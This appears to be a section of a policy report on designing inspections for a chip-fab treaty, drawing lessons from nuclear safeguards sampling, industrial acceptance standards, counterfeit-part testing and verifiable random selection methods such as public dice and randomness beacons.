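In each row, the operator does best by taking the most pins the range allows, because this requires falsifying the fewest assemblies. Inspectors therefore need to plan only for thefts of 28, 95 and 96 pins. Even so, an experienced inspector would need about 53 hours of measuring time, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. A plan with a 50% chance of detection would take 17 hours. With only 25 scanner checks, 65 camera checks and ten viewer checks, the chance of detection is 13%.

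Many quick checks don't make up for too few accurate ones. In another example, inspectors scan 20 of 2,000 assemblies and use the viewer on the rest. Their chance of detection is about 3%, because the operator can leave one pin in each assembly.

All these plans assume that the operator takes the same number of pins from each falsified assembly. Krieger and colleagues leave open whether this is the worst case for inspectors, but in their own example it isn't. An operator who needs 384 pins can take 95 from each of four assemblies and the last four from a fifth, where only the scanner would reveal the theft. This lowers the chance of detection from 90% to about 87%, or from 50% to 45% under the cheaper plan.

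Annadevula, Aghara and Joyce (2021) write in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* that IAEA experts calculate the probability of detection for a range of possible diversions and report the lowest figure. If that range leaves out unequal diversions, the reported figure can be too high.

A similar problem arises when one pond holds two kinds of fuel. Krieger and colleagues planned separately for a 90% chance of detection in each of two groups, 217 assemblies holding 1.5 kilograms of plutonium each and 297 holding 3 kilograms each. An operator who took 2 kilograms from the first group and 6 from the second would face only an 88% chance of detection. Seven more checks in each group restored the 90% chance for every split in whole kilograms, but a split of 4.5 and 3.5 kilograms still gave 89.8%.

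The 2019 paper also contained a mistake. In one example, the operator takes four pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of ten others. Krieger and colleagues calculated a 91% chance of detection if inspectors used the scanner first, but 85% if they used the camera first. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues simulated the inspection thousands of times in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification* (2021) and got 91% in both orders. The formula for using the camera first had left the ten heavily falsified assemblies out of the scanner's count. Joyce and colleagues, who included Krieger, corrected it and proved that the order doesn't matter in scenarios of this type. Governments could simulate a fab sampling plan in the same way before agreeing to it.

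The sharp limits in the table are a simplification too, although they come from field trials. Joyce and colleagues say that a detector's chance of revealing a theft rises gradually with the amount missing, along an S-shaped curve. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021) measured such curves by removing plates from fuel elements and checking the elements with a handheld detector, then used the curves in a simulation. When they also dropped the assumption of equal thefts, the performance of partial-defect measurements became much more complicated.

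### Eight ways to inspect a model fuel plant

*Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981), from the American Pacific Northwest Laboratory, is the most detailed test of a whole plant. It models plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium by pressing it into pellets, loading the pellets into rods and bundling the rods into assemblies. The plants process 200, 400 or 600 tons a year. The goal quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in 2,500 kilograms of uranium at 3% enrichment. Inspectors aim for a 95% chance of detection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year.

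Reardon and colleagues compared eight approaches, which differ in the production stage inspectors check and how accurately they measure. They assumed that the operator would choose the mix of large and small falsifications least likely to be detected. The table gives the chance of detection for plants that hold about a third of a year's output in stock.

| What inspectors measure | Error on product | Error on scrap | 200 tons | 400 tons | 600 tons |
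|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblies | 1% | 2% | 32% | 9% | 6% |
| Rods | 0.5% | 2% | 67% | 19% | 11% |
| Rods | 0.5% | 1% | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Pellets | 0.1% | 2% | 91% | 50% | 27% |
| Pellets | 0.05% | 2% | 91% | 54% | 28% |
| Pellets | 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 54% | 29% |
| Pellets | 0.1% | 0.5% | 91% | 56% | 30% |
| Pellets | 0.05% | 0.5% | 92% | 59% | 32% |

None of the approaches reaches a 95% chance of detection, and at the largest plant the best one detects less than a third of diversions. The goal quantity is 1.25% of a year's output at the smallest plant but only 0.42% at the largest, while the uncertainty in the operator's accounts stays near 0.3% of output. An operator of a large plant therefore does best by spreading small falsifications through the accounts, and in the model the operators of the two larger plants hid nothing in large defects. Larger stocks also lower the chance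 of detection. With about 80% of a year's output in stock, the chance of detection at the middle plant under the fourth approach in the table falls from 50% to 32%.

More measurements do little to raise the chance of detection at the largest plant. When Reardon and colleagues cut the number of accurate measurements there from 144 to 49, the chance fell only from 28.5% to 25.1%. At the smallest plant with large stocks, a cut from 93 to 43 lowered it from 89% to 62%. The full plans used at most 61% of the inspection days that the safeguards rules allow, so the rules did not limit the sample size, though laboratory capacity, staffing and cost still could.

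A companion study, *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981), varied seven inputs together. The inspectors' measurement accuracy, the goal quantity and the plant's output had the most effect on detection. In a fab, negotiators would set the goal quantity and market demand would largely determine output, so accuracy is the only one of the three that inspectors could improve.

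Inspectors did much better against gross defects. A rod holds 2.9 kilograms of uranium, so an operator who replaced the contents of whole rods with natural or depleted uranium would have to falsify 862 of them. To have a 95% chance of finding one, inspectors would need to test 237 rods a year at the smallest plant and 711 at the largest. A portable detector can test up to four rods an hour, so even the largest plant would need only about two days of testing a month. But a rod can leave storage 11 days after production, so inspectors who come once a month would never see many of them.

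Whether inspectors could detect partial defects and biases depended on where in the plant the operator took the uranium. If the operator took it before workers loaded pellets into rods, inspectors could detect the loss by sampling pellets at random, although perhaps with less than a 95% chance. If the operator took it later, inspectors probably couldn't detect the loss without additional measures such as cameras. Finished assemblies were in principle the best place to check, because the operator has little chance to change them before shipment. However, no instrument could measure them accurately at the time, and the 1% error in the table was optimistic.

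Advance notice made one kind of cheating especially hard to detect. An operator could take 75 kilograms of uranium-235 at the start of the process and make up the difference with natural uranium, which would lower the average enrichment of a year's pellets at the smallest plant from 3.00% to 2.96%. Reardon and colleagues assumed that, with a week's warning, the operator would have genuine 3.00% pellets at the loading station when inspectors arrived. Their remedy was to open some finished rods still in storage and analyse the pellets chemically. If results scatter by 0.02 percentage points, one sample from a batch has a 64% chance of revealing the shortfall, and three samples have about a 97% chance. If results scatter by 0.05 points, inspectors need 17 samples for a 95% chance.

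They thought the easiest way to hide missing bulk material was probably to overstate the contents of waste and scrap barrels, which are the hardest items to measure. They suggested recovering scrap promptly and turning waste into a form that is easier to measure. The fab equivalent of prompt recovery would be a deadline for destroying rejected wafers.

### What changes when the item is a wafer

The poor results at large fuel plants come from measurement error. A fab's counts of working dies have the same problem, because a small systematic error limits what inspectors can detect. Its wafer counts can avoid the problem because they can be exact, however large the fab is.

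Checking an item's contents is much harder in a fab than at a nuclear site. Inspectors can test a fuel rod without opening it because its radiation passes through the metal casing. They can't test wafers in a closed box this way, because they have to infer a wafer's contents from its pattern.

The best point for checking also differs between a fab and the fuel plant. At the fuel plant, inspectors could measure most accurately while the pellets were still loose, but checking that early gave the operator time to change what they had checked. In a fab, inspectors get the most information by examining finished wafers just before sawing. This also leaves the operator the least time to swap them, provided the inspectors seal the rest of the lot until it reaches the packaging plant.

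Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much of an item must be missing before each instrument can detect it. Without such figures for images of dies, nobody can work out the fab equivalent of the 28-pin theft. Researchers could get them by making dies with known changes, mixing them with correct ones and recording which changes inspectors find. The study by Puschner and colleagues, described earlier, began this work on older chips.

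The IAEA estimates that a state would need three to twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into metal parts for a bomb, and uses such estimates to decide how quickly inspectors must detect a loss. A fab agreement would need a similar estimate of how long it would take to secretly turn diverted dies into working accelerators, to decide how often inspectors should visit. Nobody has published an agreed one.

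## Industrial quality sampling and why a cheat could pass it

Factories judge goods from samples far more often than nuclear inspectors do. A buyer who receives a shipment of chips, or a chip maker about to send out a tray of dies, tests some of them and then passes or rejects the whole batch. Quality engineers call this acceptance sampling. Its published standards already cover electronic parts, so negotiators might be tempted to copy one into a fab agreement. (The standards call a batch a "lot", whatever its size, so "batch" is used here to avoid confusion with a box of 25 wafers.)

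### A sample size, an acceptance number and a curve

The simplest plan has a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Inspectors draw n items at random and pass the batch if c or fewer are bad. In a zero-acceptance plan, c is 0.

A batch with more bad items is less likely to pass. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of passing against the share of bad items, and engineers usually describe it by two points. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a share of bad items that the buyer will tolerate, and a typical plan passes a batch at that level about 95% of the time. The remaining 5% is the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a batch that was good enough. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is the share at which the plan passes a batch only 10% of the time, and ASTM (2008) includes that figure in its definition. The 10% is the consumer's risk. A buyer needs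 both points because the AQL alone does not give the chance that a particular batch will pass (ASTM, 2009).

Suppose a buyer sets an AQL of 1% and receives 1,000 items. The standard table, which QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) reproduces, gives a sample of 80 for any batch of 501 to 1,200 at the usual inspection level. The acceptance number is two. If r of the N items are bad, the batch passes with probability

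P = sum over i = 0, 1, 2 of C(r, i) × C(N − r, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten bad items in the batch, the sample contains none of them 43% of the time, one 38% of the time and two 15% of the time, so the batch passes 96% of the time.

In the example fab, the 1,000 items are one day's finished wafers, and a bad item is a mislabelled wafer that holds 42 accelerators. The last column shows the chance that the lot passes when inspectors draw the same 80 wafers but reject the lot if any is mislabelled.

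| Mislabelled wafers | Hidden accelerators | Passes with up to two allowed | Passes with none allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.5%) | 210 | 99.6% | 66% |
| 10 (1%) | 420 | 96% | 43% |
| 20 (2%) | 840 | 79% | 19% |
| 30 (3%) | 1,260 | 56% | 8% |
| 50 (5%) | 2,100 | 22% | 1% |

The usual plan's lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is about 6.4%, so the operator would have to hide nearly 2,700 accelerators in a single day before the plan had a 90% chance of rejecting the batch.

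### The standards behind the table

The table goes back to the Second World War, when the American military wanted to accept munitions without inspecting every one. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, the Army stopped supporting the military version in 1995, and civilian bodies now maintain its descendants. These are the American standard ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international standard ISO 2859-1. ISO published a new edition of its standard in January 2026 and intends it for a continuing series of batches that one producer makes by one process.

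For measured quantities, such as a transistor's voltage, the matching standards are ISO 3951 and ANSI/ASQ Z1.9. Inspectors calculate the average and scatter of the sample and use a bell curve to estimate what share of the batch falls outside the limits. A measurement gives more information than a pass or fail, so about 40 measurements can replace the 80 checks above. But the method works only if the bad items are in the tail of the same curve as the good ones. Ten accelerator wafers among 990 phone wafers are a separate product, and if none of them is in the sample, inspectors can't detect them from the average and scatter of the phone wafers.

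Harold Dodge and Harry Romig drew up two older sets of tables at Bell Telephone Laboratories around 1930. They assumed that the factory would inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. One set minimizes inspection for a chosen LTPD and suits buyers who care about each batch separately, according to GlobalSpec. The other limits the share of items that are still bad after inspection, averaged over many batches.

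That second kind of guarantee is a poor fit for a treaty. Under the 80-item plan, an operator that put 27 mislabelled wafers into each day's output would get an average of about 16 through, even if inspectors fully sorted every rejected batch. It would have 5,000 accelerators after eight days. This assumes that inspectors treat a rejected batch as a quality problem and let production continue. The tables were designed for customers who do this.

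Chip makers also follow product-specific rules. The American military specification for transistors and diodes, *MIL-PRF-19500P*, requires two groups of conformance tests on every lot. JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, has rules for qualifying new products that commonly require testing 77 chips from each of three production lots with no failures. Zero failures among 231 chips corresponds to an LTPD of 1%. Both sets of tests check whether chips work and last, so an undeclared accelerator could pass them as easily as a declared one.

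### Using the allowance

An operator facing the 80-item plan could hide ten wafers a day for 12 days, enough for about 5,000 accelerators, with a 62% chance that no batch would be rejected. Over those 12 days, inspectors would examine an average of about ten mislabelled wafers and record them as within tolerance. If the operator instead hid five wafers a day for 24 days, the chance of no rejections would rise to 90%.

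With the same 80 draws a day but an acceptance number of zero, the operator would escape detection about one time in 23,000 at either pace. Going slowly helps only when the acceptance number is above zero, because that allowance resets every day.

Publishing the plan makes this worse, because the operator then knows how much it can hide. The operator can also choose how to group its output into batches, and the sample size in the table grows much more slowly than the batch, from 80 for 1,000 items to 500 for 90,000. If the operator presented all 90,000 wafers in the example fab as one batch, inspectors would draw 500 and accept the batch with up to ten bad wafers in the sample. If 120 of the 90,000 were mislabelled, the sample would have a 49% chance of including at least one, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of including the 11 needed for rejection. The even, zero-acceptance draw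 described earlier is safe to publish because it allows no bad wafers in the sample, though inspectors would still have to define the list themselves.

### Earning lighter inspection

The standards allow smaller samples when a supplier has a good record. For a batch of 2,000 items at an AQL of 1.5%, the normal plan draws 125 and allows up to five bad ones, while ISO's reduced plan draws 50 and allows up to three. If the items are wafers and 100 are mislabelled, enough for 4,200 accelerators, the batch passes 40% of the time under the normal plan and 76% under the reduced one.

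ISO uses a running score to decide when inspection can be reduced. Under most plans, a batch adds three points if it would also have passed at the next stricter AQL, and resets the score to zero if it would not. Reduced inspection becomes available at 30 points, so ten good batches in a row are enough. For an honest manufacturer, ten good batches are fair evidence that the machines are running well and that the next batch will probably be similar. An operator planning to cheat can behave honestly for ten batches first. In the example fab, that would take ten days if each day's output were a batch.

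The 2026 edition also adds rules for skip-lot inspection, under which some of a qualified producer's batches, chosen at random, pass without inspection. If the operator learned which batches inspectors would skip while it could still change what went into them, it could put everything it wanted to hide in those batches. ISO lets the responsible authority decide whether to allow these reductions, so a fab agreement could use the tables without them. When the IAEA relaxes its checks in a state, it relies on more evidence than a run of clean samples.

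### Letting the producer hold the samples

Buyers often rely on the seller to do the testing. Under one set of Boeing purchasing terms for electronic parts, the seller carries out the sample inspection while a Boeing representative watches. The terms use the same military table at an AQL of 1%, so a shipment of 1,000 parts would get the 80-item plan. The representative also opens two parts or 1% of the shipment, whichever is more. If ten of the 1,000 parts were fakes, opening ten parts would have about a 10% chance of exposing at least one. A military specification for capacitors, *MIL-PRF-55365H*, allows a manufacturer to replace one of the lot tests with its production tests if it tests every unit at least as strictly and the authorities approve.

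A witness can confirm that the seller ran the test properly but may not know how the seller picked the 80 parts. If a fab operator picked the wafers, it could offer only good ones, and the chance of detection would be zero whatever the sample size.

Boeing's terms also allow the seller to rescreen a failed batch and submit it again under the same plan. This makes sense for an honest seller, because rescreening removes the bad parts. But if an operator resubmitted the same wafers unchanged, a batch with 3% mislabelled would pass within two attempts 81% of the time, compared with 56% on the first. After a second failure, the seller must find the cause and get approval before trying again.

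### Counterfeit parts

Some chip buyers have to assume that someone is trying to deceive them. Criminals strip used chips from scrapped electronics, sand off the markings and sell the chips as new. SAE International sets engineering standards for the aerospace and car industries. Its *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) covers parts that a buyer can't trace to the manufacturer, or that came from a broker or independent distributor.

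AS6171 requires an acceptance number of zero, according to PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit test laboratories. If the laboratory finds one suspect part, it stops and notifies the customer, who can order a bigger sample or a test of the whole lot. The standard has separate sampling tables for lots of more than 200 parts and for smaller lots. The checklist doesn't reproduce the tables, but it traces the plan to a series of sample sizes in the American military specification for microcircuits. For comparison, a zero-acceptance sample from a very large lot with a 10% consumer's risk needs 22 parts for an LTPD of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%.

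The laboratory, not the seller, draws the samples, according to *SAE AS6171* (2022), an overview by Azarian, who chaired the responsible committee. Technicians inspect the whole lot externally and use samples for the other tests, such as X-ray imaging, electrical measurement and opening the package. The amount of testing depends on which of five risk levels applies. At the moderate level, the default when nobody has assessed the risk, the target confidence is 65%. This confidence is based on an average over those of SAE's 69 listed defects that could reveal a fake part of that type.

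A counterfeiter who knows the tests can choose the defects they cover worst, so inspectors in a fab would want to raise the lowest coverage rather than the average, for the same reason that they sample every product at the same rate. SAE International's *Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) instead describes how to pick the sequence of tests that gives the highest average coverage for a given cost and time. It does require the laboratory to report which defects its tests don't cover, or cover too poorly.

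Two categories in Azarian's list of counterfeits resemble ways a fab operator might cheat. "Overproduced" parts are extra units from a real production run, and "out-of-spec" parts are rejects that someone sold anyway. Most of the tests detect signs of reworking, such as ghost markings or the wrong metal on the leads, and a die fresh from the proper production line would have none. A third category, tampered parts, covers chips altered to do something hidden, and an accelerator with its safeguard disabled would be similar. As of 2022, AS6171 did not cover tampered parts, though the committee was working on methods. Azarian also says the field lacks unbiased data on how well the tests detect different kinds of counterfeit, so the detection rates are partly a matter of judgement.

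### Where the industrial standards fit

Acceptance sampling tolerates some bad parts because a bad part usually has a small, known cost. Levinson's *How to Design Attribute* describes batches of more than 10,000 dies at a Harris Semiconductor plant in Pennsylvania. If more than about 98% of a batch works, it is usually cheaper to ship it and throw away the failures after assembly than to test every die. In one of Levinson's examples, inspectors draw 78 items and accept the batch if at most one is bad. A batch with 0.5% bad items passes 94% of the time, and one with 5% passes 9% of the time. Tolerating some bad parts is reasonable when faults are random and the producer is honest and gains nothing by making them worse.

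The standards also contain plans much closer to what treaty inspectors need. ISO 2859-2 is for isolated batches, where there is no past record to reward with lighter inspection. Its plans are indexed by limiting quality (another name for the LTPD) instead of the AQL. ISO's *Double sampling plans by attributes with minimal sample sizes* (2017) notes that interest has shifted towards smaller acceptance numbers as manufacturing has improved, and that some production runs are now too short for the switching rules to work.

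Setting the acceptance number to zero doesn't guarantee that a plan will catch a cheat. A plan that draws 34 of 1,000 wafers and allows no defects has about the same 6.4% LTPD as the 80-item plan, with less than half the work. But it would catch an operator hiding ten wafers only 29% of the time. Lowering the LTPD to 1%, or ten wafers in 1,000, takes 206 draws. For the whole fab, 120 wafers among 90,000 is an LTPD of 0.13%, and the zero-acceptance sample is the same 1,711 wafers that the IAEA's formula gave earlier. Industrial sampling and the IAEA use the same arithmetic once a goal quantity replaces the buyer's tolerance.

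Negotiators could still borrow other parts of the industrial rules. Industrial plans state the honest producer's risk as well as the buyer's, and a fab operator would want that figure in writing before agreeing. *MIL-PRF-19500P* counts a lot as failed if the manufacturer withdraws it after a failed test and doesn't resubmit it, and a similar rule would stop an operator from quietly pulling a suspicious lot. AS6171 requires laboratories to prove they can identify known counterfeits before they test anyone's parts. Fab inspectors could take a similar exam, using the deliberately altered dies suggested earlier for measuring detection rates.

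## Random and unannounced selection that both sides can trust

Every sample size so far assumes that inspectors draw at random and that the operator can't foresee the result. The operator also needs assurance that the draw is random, because if inspectors choose wafers in private, it can't tell whether they took a customer's newest design by chance or because someone wanted to see it. A good procedure lets each side check the draw without trusting the other.

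### Fixing the list before drawing the number

For a fab, the procedure could have five steps.

1. The operator numbers every lot and wafer in the building and hands over the list, or a commitment to it (explained below).
2. From then until the inspectors have their sample, no lot may leave the building, change its label or go to scrap. Production can continue.
3. The two sides produce a random number, called the seed, that neither could have known during step 1.
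4. A published rule turns the seed into item numbers.
5. Inspectors watch the fab fetch each selected box and seal it on the spot.

The operator must finalize the numbered list of lots before the random seed is known. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, a 2018 paper on election audits, notes that an adversary who knew the seed early might arrange the stack of ballots so that the audit picked misleading ones. Similarly, an operator who knew that numbers 14, 207 and 3,310 would be selected could give those numbers to correctly labelled lots.

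A commitment lets the operator fix the list without showing it. A hash function turns any text into a short string of digits, and nobody can find a second text that gives the same string. The operator hands over the hash of its list on the first day. If it later produces an altered list, the hash won't match.

Step 4 needs a rule that gives everyone who has the seed the same lots in the same order. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits*, recommends writing the seed followed by a comma and a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on), and hashing each line with the standard function SHA-256. Inspectors could divide each result by the number of lots, use the remainder as a lot number and skip repeats.

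Recomputing the numbers doesn't prove that anyone opened the right boxes. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* notes that there is no obvious way to verify afterwards that auditors examined the correct ballots. Step 5 therefore needs people present, and the fab's own transport log can't replace them.

### Ways to produce the number

One of several selection methods in the IAEA's 1982 manual uses a printed table of 5,000 random four-digit numbers, which the inspector starts reading at an arbitrary point. In the manual's example, an inspector picking 48 of 360 items reads down the last three digits, ignores anything above 360, and needs 51 numbers because three come up twice. The table is public, but the inspector chooses the starting point, and the operator can't tell whether that choice was arbitrary or deliberate.

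Another method uses a pocket calculator. For the same 360 items, the inspector picks a three-digit decimal such as 0.298, multiplies it by 997 and keeps the part after the decimal point, 0.106. Half of that is 0.053, so the first pick is item 53. The inspector then repeats the steps starting from 0.106. Only 1,000 three-digit starting values exist, so an operator could list every possible sample in advance.

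The samples also have a pattern. The items in the manual's example all have odd numbers. In fact, any three-digit seed gives either all odd numbers or all even ones for this list, because multiplying by 997 never changes the remainder when the three digits are divided by four. An operator who falsified only even-numbered items would escape about half the time, under a plan meant to catch it 95% of the time. The manual reports that the generator behind this method had passed standard tests of randomness. (A longer seed avoids the problem.)

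Inspectors could also bring a list that a computer at headquarters printed before they left, and under the manual's rules they must never reuse one at the same plant. The operator can't check that such a list was drawn at random. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) describes the general problem that someone who receives a random number from a remote provider can't tell whether the provider really drew it or prepared it beforehand.

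Election officials roll dice in public to choose which ballots to audit, so that both sides can trust the selection. Colorado generates a seed from 20 rolls of ten-sided dice and feeds that seed to SHA-256. In 2022, the first year all 67 Pennsylvania counties had to take part in such an audit (Votebeat, 2022), state officials rolled 20 digits and typed them into audit software that picked the batches of ballots (Route Fifty, *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice*). In Georgia, a dice roll in the state Capitol determined the batches for all 159 counties, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

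Twenty ten-sided dice can land in 10^20 ways, so an operator who tested a billion seeds a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Someone could still load the dice or misread them. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for ballot audits, suggests that officials and observers could both contribute to the seed. In a fab, each side could roll its own die for every digit, add the two and keep the last digit of the sum. The result is fair if either die is fair, provided neither side can adjust its roll in response to the other's. Cordero, who studied the use of dice in audits, reported that some election officials avoided dice because of their association with gambling.

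The two sides can also select lots at random without dice. *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (2020) describes how a country and a verifier could choose which firms to check. Each names a number, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the length of the list identifies the firm. With 3,600 lots, if the inspectors name 2,917 and the operator names 1,508, the sum is 4,425 and the choice is lot 825. But an operator who hears the inspectors' number first can control the result, for example by naming 723 to get lot 40.

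To prevent this, the two sides exchange hashes of their numbers before either reveals its number. Each side must add a long random string to its number before hashing, or the other side could hash all 3,600 possible numbers and find the match.

Whoever reveals last can still work out the result before anyone else and refuse to reveal if it is bad. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) calls this last-revealer bias and mentions two remedies: a financial penalty for withholding, and a calculation so slow that the last party can't finish it in time. In an inspection, a simpler remedy is to count a refusal to reveal as a failure.

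A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use one that publishes every three seconds. Independent organisations run it jointly, and none of them can predict or control a value unless enough of them collude. In their protocol, the holder of private data commits to a list, and the value published two rounds later picks the sample. Karamuk and colleagues built the protocol for audits of data such as secret AI test questions, and have tried it only on a local test system. If rival governments don't trust the current beacon operators, they could set up their own beacon with neutral states among the operators.

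With a verifiable random function, only the holder of a secret key can compute the output for a given input, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The next table compares the methods.

| Method | Who could bias it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed table or calculator | The inspector who picks the starting point | Nobody, unless the choice was public |
| List from headquarters | Whoever runs the program | Nobody outside headquarters |
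| Public dice | Anyone who can load or misread them | Everyone who watches |
| Secret numbers from both sides | Whoever reveals last, by refusing | Both sides |
| Public beacon | Enough of its operators acting together | Anyone |
| Verifiable random function | The key holder, by choosing a convenient key or input | Anyone with the public key |

Dice are probably good enough for a draw in the fab. They need no cryptography beyond the hash, and a diplomat can understand them. Beacons are more useful when inspectors aren't present.

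### The danger of drawing again

A random draw is no longer fair if one side can reject it and get another. Suppose each draw has probability P of catching a violation, and the operator can cancel any draw it dislikes and get a fresh one. The operator escapes detection if any of g draws misses the violation, which has probability 1 − P^g. With a 95% chance of detection per draw and ten draws, the operator's chance of escape is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

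| Chance of detection in one draw | 1 draw | 2 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 39% | 61% | 85% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row shows the earlier plan, which examines 375 of 90,000 wafers. A single redraw makes that plan nearly useless. Inspectors could compensate by drawing more wafers, but to keep the operator's chance of escape at 5% over ten draws, they would have to examine about 3,870 wafers each time instead of 2,219.

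The operator might not need to ask openly. Karamuk and colleagues describe a data holder who commits to several versions of the same list, perhaps in different orders, and shows only the one whose sample looks clean. In their example, auditors sample 100 items from a list of 1,000 that contains ten bad ones. The holder escapes detection 35% of the time with one commitment and 88% of the time with five secret ones. To prevent this, they propose agreeing on a name for each draw in advance. Several independent servers record the commitment, each accepting only one per name, and the auditors ask the servers which one they hold. Inspectors in a fab can get the same protection more simply by receiving a single signed list in person.

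An operator could also get a redraw by saying that a machine has made a selected box unavailable. If the rule lets inspectors move on to the next number whenever a box is inside a furnace or the operator reports a jam on the track, the operator could find an excuse for each mislabelled lot that comes up, and there would be only a few. Under a stricter rule, inspectors wait for the box and seal it when it emerges. If it never emerges, it should count as mislabelled, just as Karamuk and colleagues treat an audit as failed when the holder doesn't produce a selected item.

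Inspectors could abuse redraws as well. If they select 375 of the fab's 3,600 lots, any particular lot has about a 10% chance of selection. If they could secretly repeat the draw ten times and keep the result they liked, they would have a 67% chance of getting a particular lot they wanted to study. *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (2016) describes a similar worry about elections in which officials make random choices during the count. The election commission wants to be able to answer both a candidate who blames bad luck on a biased count and one who demands a recount in the hope of better luck. A single public seed lets the commission answer both. For the same reason, *SOBA* specifies selecting the seed only once.

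### How much warning the operator gets

Inspectors under existing regimes rarely arrive completely unannounced. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. Its agreements also allow some routine inspections without notice. Under the additional protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

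New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The American base at Minot had 24 hours' notice of its first inspection. Slides from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show that Russian inspectors named the site they wanted to see after arriving in the United States, so the host country knew a visit was coming before it knew where. A treaty annex on NTI's website also required the host to approve the inspectors' flight plan, so complete surprise was impossible.

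The older START treaty let the inspecting side choose at random up to 40% of the bases involved in a missile exercise, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website. No arms control treaty appears to have used a joint random draw that the host could check, so election audits are the closest working example of one.

Unannounced inspections can find undeclared changes. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors on a surprise visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg. But such inspections depend on the host's cooperation. Russia refused to allow New START inspections and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024).

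Twenty-four hours' notice would give a fab time to hide lots. The example fab finishes 40 lots a day, so five mislabelled ones could leave among the ordinary shipments. Even two hours' notice might be enough. Overhead vehicles move at a few metres per second, so a box could cross a 500-metre building in a few minutes if the track were clear, while inspectors at the gate might need half an hour to pass security and put on cleanroom suits. These are rough assumptions, because nobody appears to have published figures for how quickly a fab could hide a particular box.

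During the delay, the operator couldn't turn an accelerator wafer into a phone processor, because it can't undo the etched layers. But it could move the box, scrap the wafers, change the label in the production software, or use a sorting machine to move wafers between boxes. The freeze in step 2 would need to start when the operator learns of the visit, not when inspectors enter the cleanroom.

At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can avoid the need for an immediate freeze by having operators declare what they have before they learn of an inspection. Operators send data on their receipts, stocks and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, for example every day, and inspectors come on random dates at short notice. A fab could commit to its full lot list every evening in the same way. If the operator learned of an inspection the next morning and removed a mislabelled lot, that lot would be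 missing if it was randomly selected, and a missing lot would count as a failure.

The operator could still put genuine phone wafers in the box. It would need spares with the same serial numbers, which it could prepare in advance, and cameras on the sorting machines would make the swap riskier. It could also borrow wafers from a neighbouring fab. The IAEA guards against borrowing between nuclear plants by inspecting them at the same time or within a short period. For two fabs joined by a track, inspectors should take both lists at the same time and draw the sample from them together.

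If the inspection room can receive and seal one box every two minutes, 375 boxes will take 12.5 hours, and an operator who has the whole list of numbers would have most of that time to tamper with the last boxes. Inspectors could instead draw 20 lots, seal them, and only then produce the seed for the next 20, which cuts the operator's warning to about 40 minutes. Every lot drawn stays in the sample, so these later draws are not redraws.

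The date of the visit needs a separate draw. With dice or a beacon, the operator would see the result as soon as the inspectors did, but a verifiable random function would keep it secret. Suppose inspectors want the 1-in-91 daily chance of a visit discussed earlier. Each morning they feed the date and a fresh beacon value into the function and set out if the output falls in the lowest 1/91 of its range. When they arrive, they show the operator the proof that the output is correct. At the end of the year they publish the outputs for every day, so the operator can check that they came on exactly the days the rule required. The beacon value stops the inspectors from working out the year's schedule in advance or choosing a secret key that produces the schedule they want. If the key leaked, however, the operator would know each morning whether to expect them.

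### What the operator might object to

No chipmaker appears to have published its objections to sampling, so the objections here are inferred from how fabs work. An obvious one is the cost of the wafers that inspectors remove. A fair draw doesn't reduce that cost, but it gives every wafer of the same kind the same chance of being removed, so the operator can tell customers in advance what share of their wafers they can expect to lose.

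Inspectors from a rival country might also use a private draw to harass a customer, repeatedly picking its lots to delay its orders. The operator could only look for suspicious patterns. If the customer had 10% of the lots, 375 picks would include 37 or 38 of its lots on average, and anything from about 27 to 48 would be normal chance variation. Inspectors could therefore add several extra lots at each visit without being detected. With a public seed and rule, the operator can recompute the whole list and catch even a single wrong pick.

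Inspectors will sometimes have a good reason to choose a particular lot, such as a whistleblower's tip. Rivest sees nothing wrong with auditors examining deliberately chosen ballots, as long as they keep them out of the random sample used in the statistics. A fab agreement could likewise let inspectors choose a few lots per visit, kept separate from the random sample. Capping the number would limit harassment, much as New START's annual quota did.

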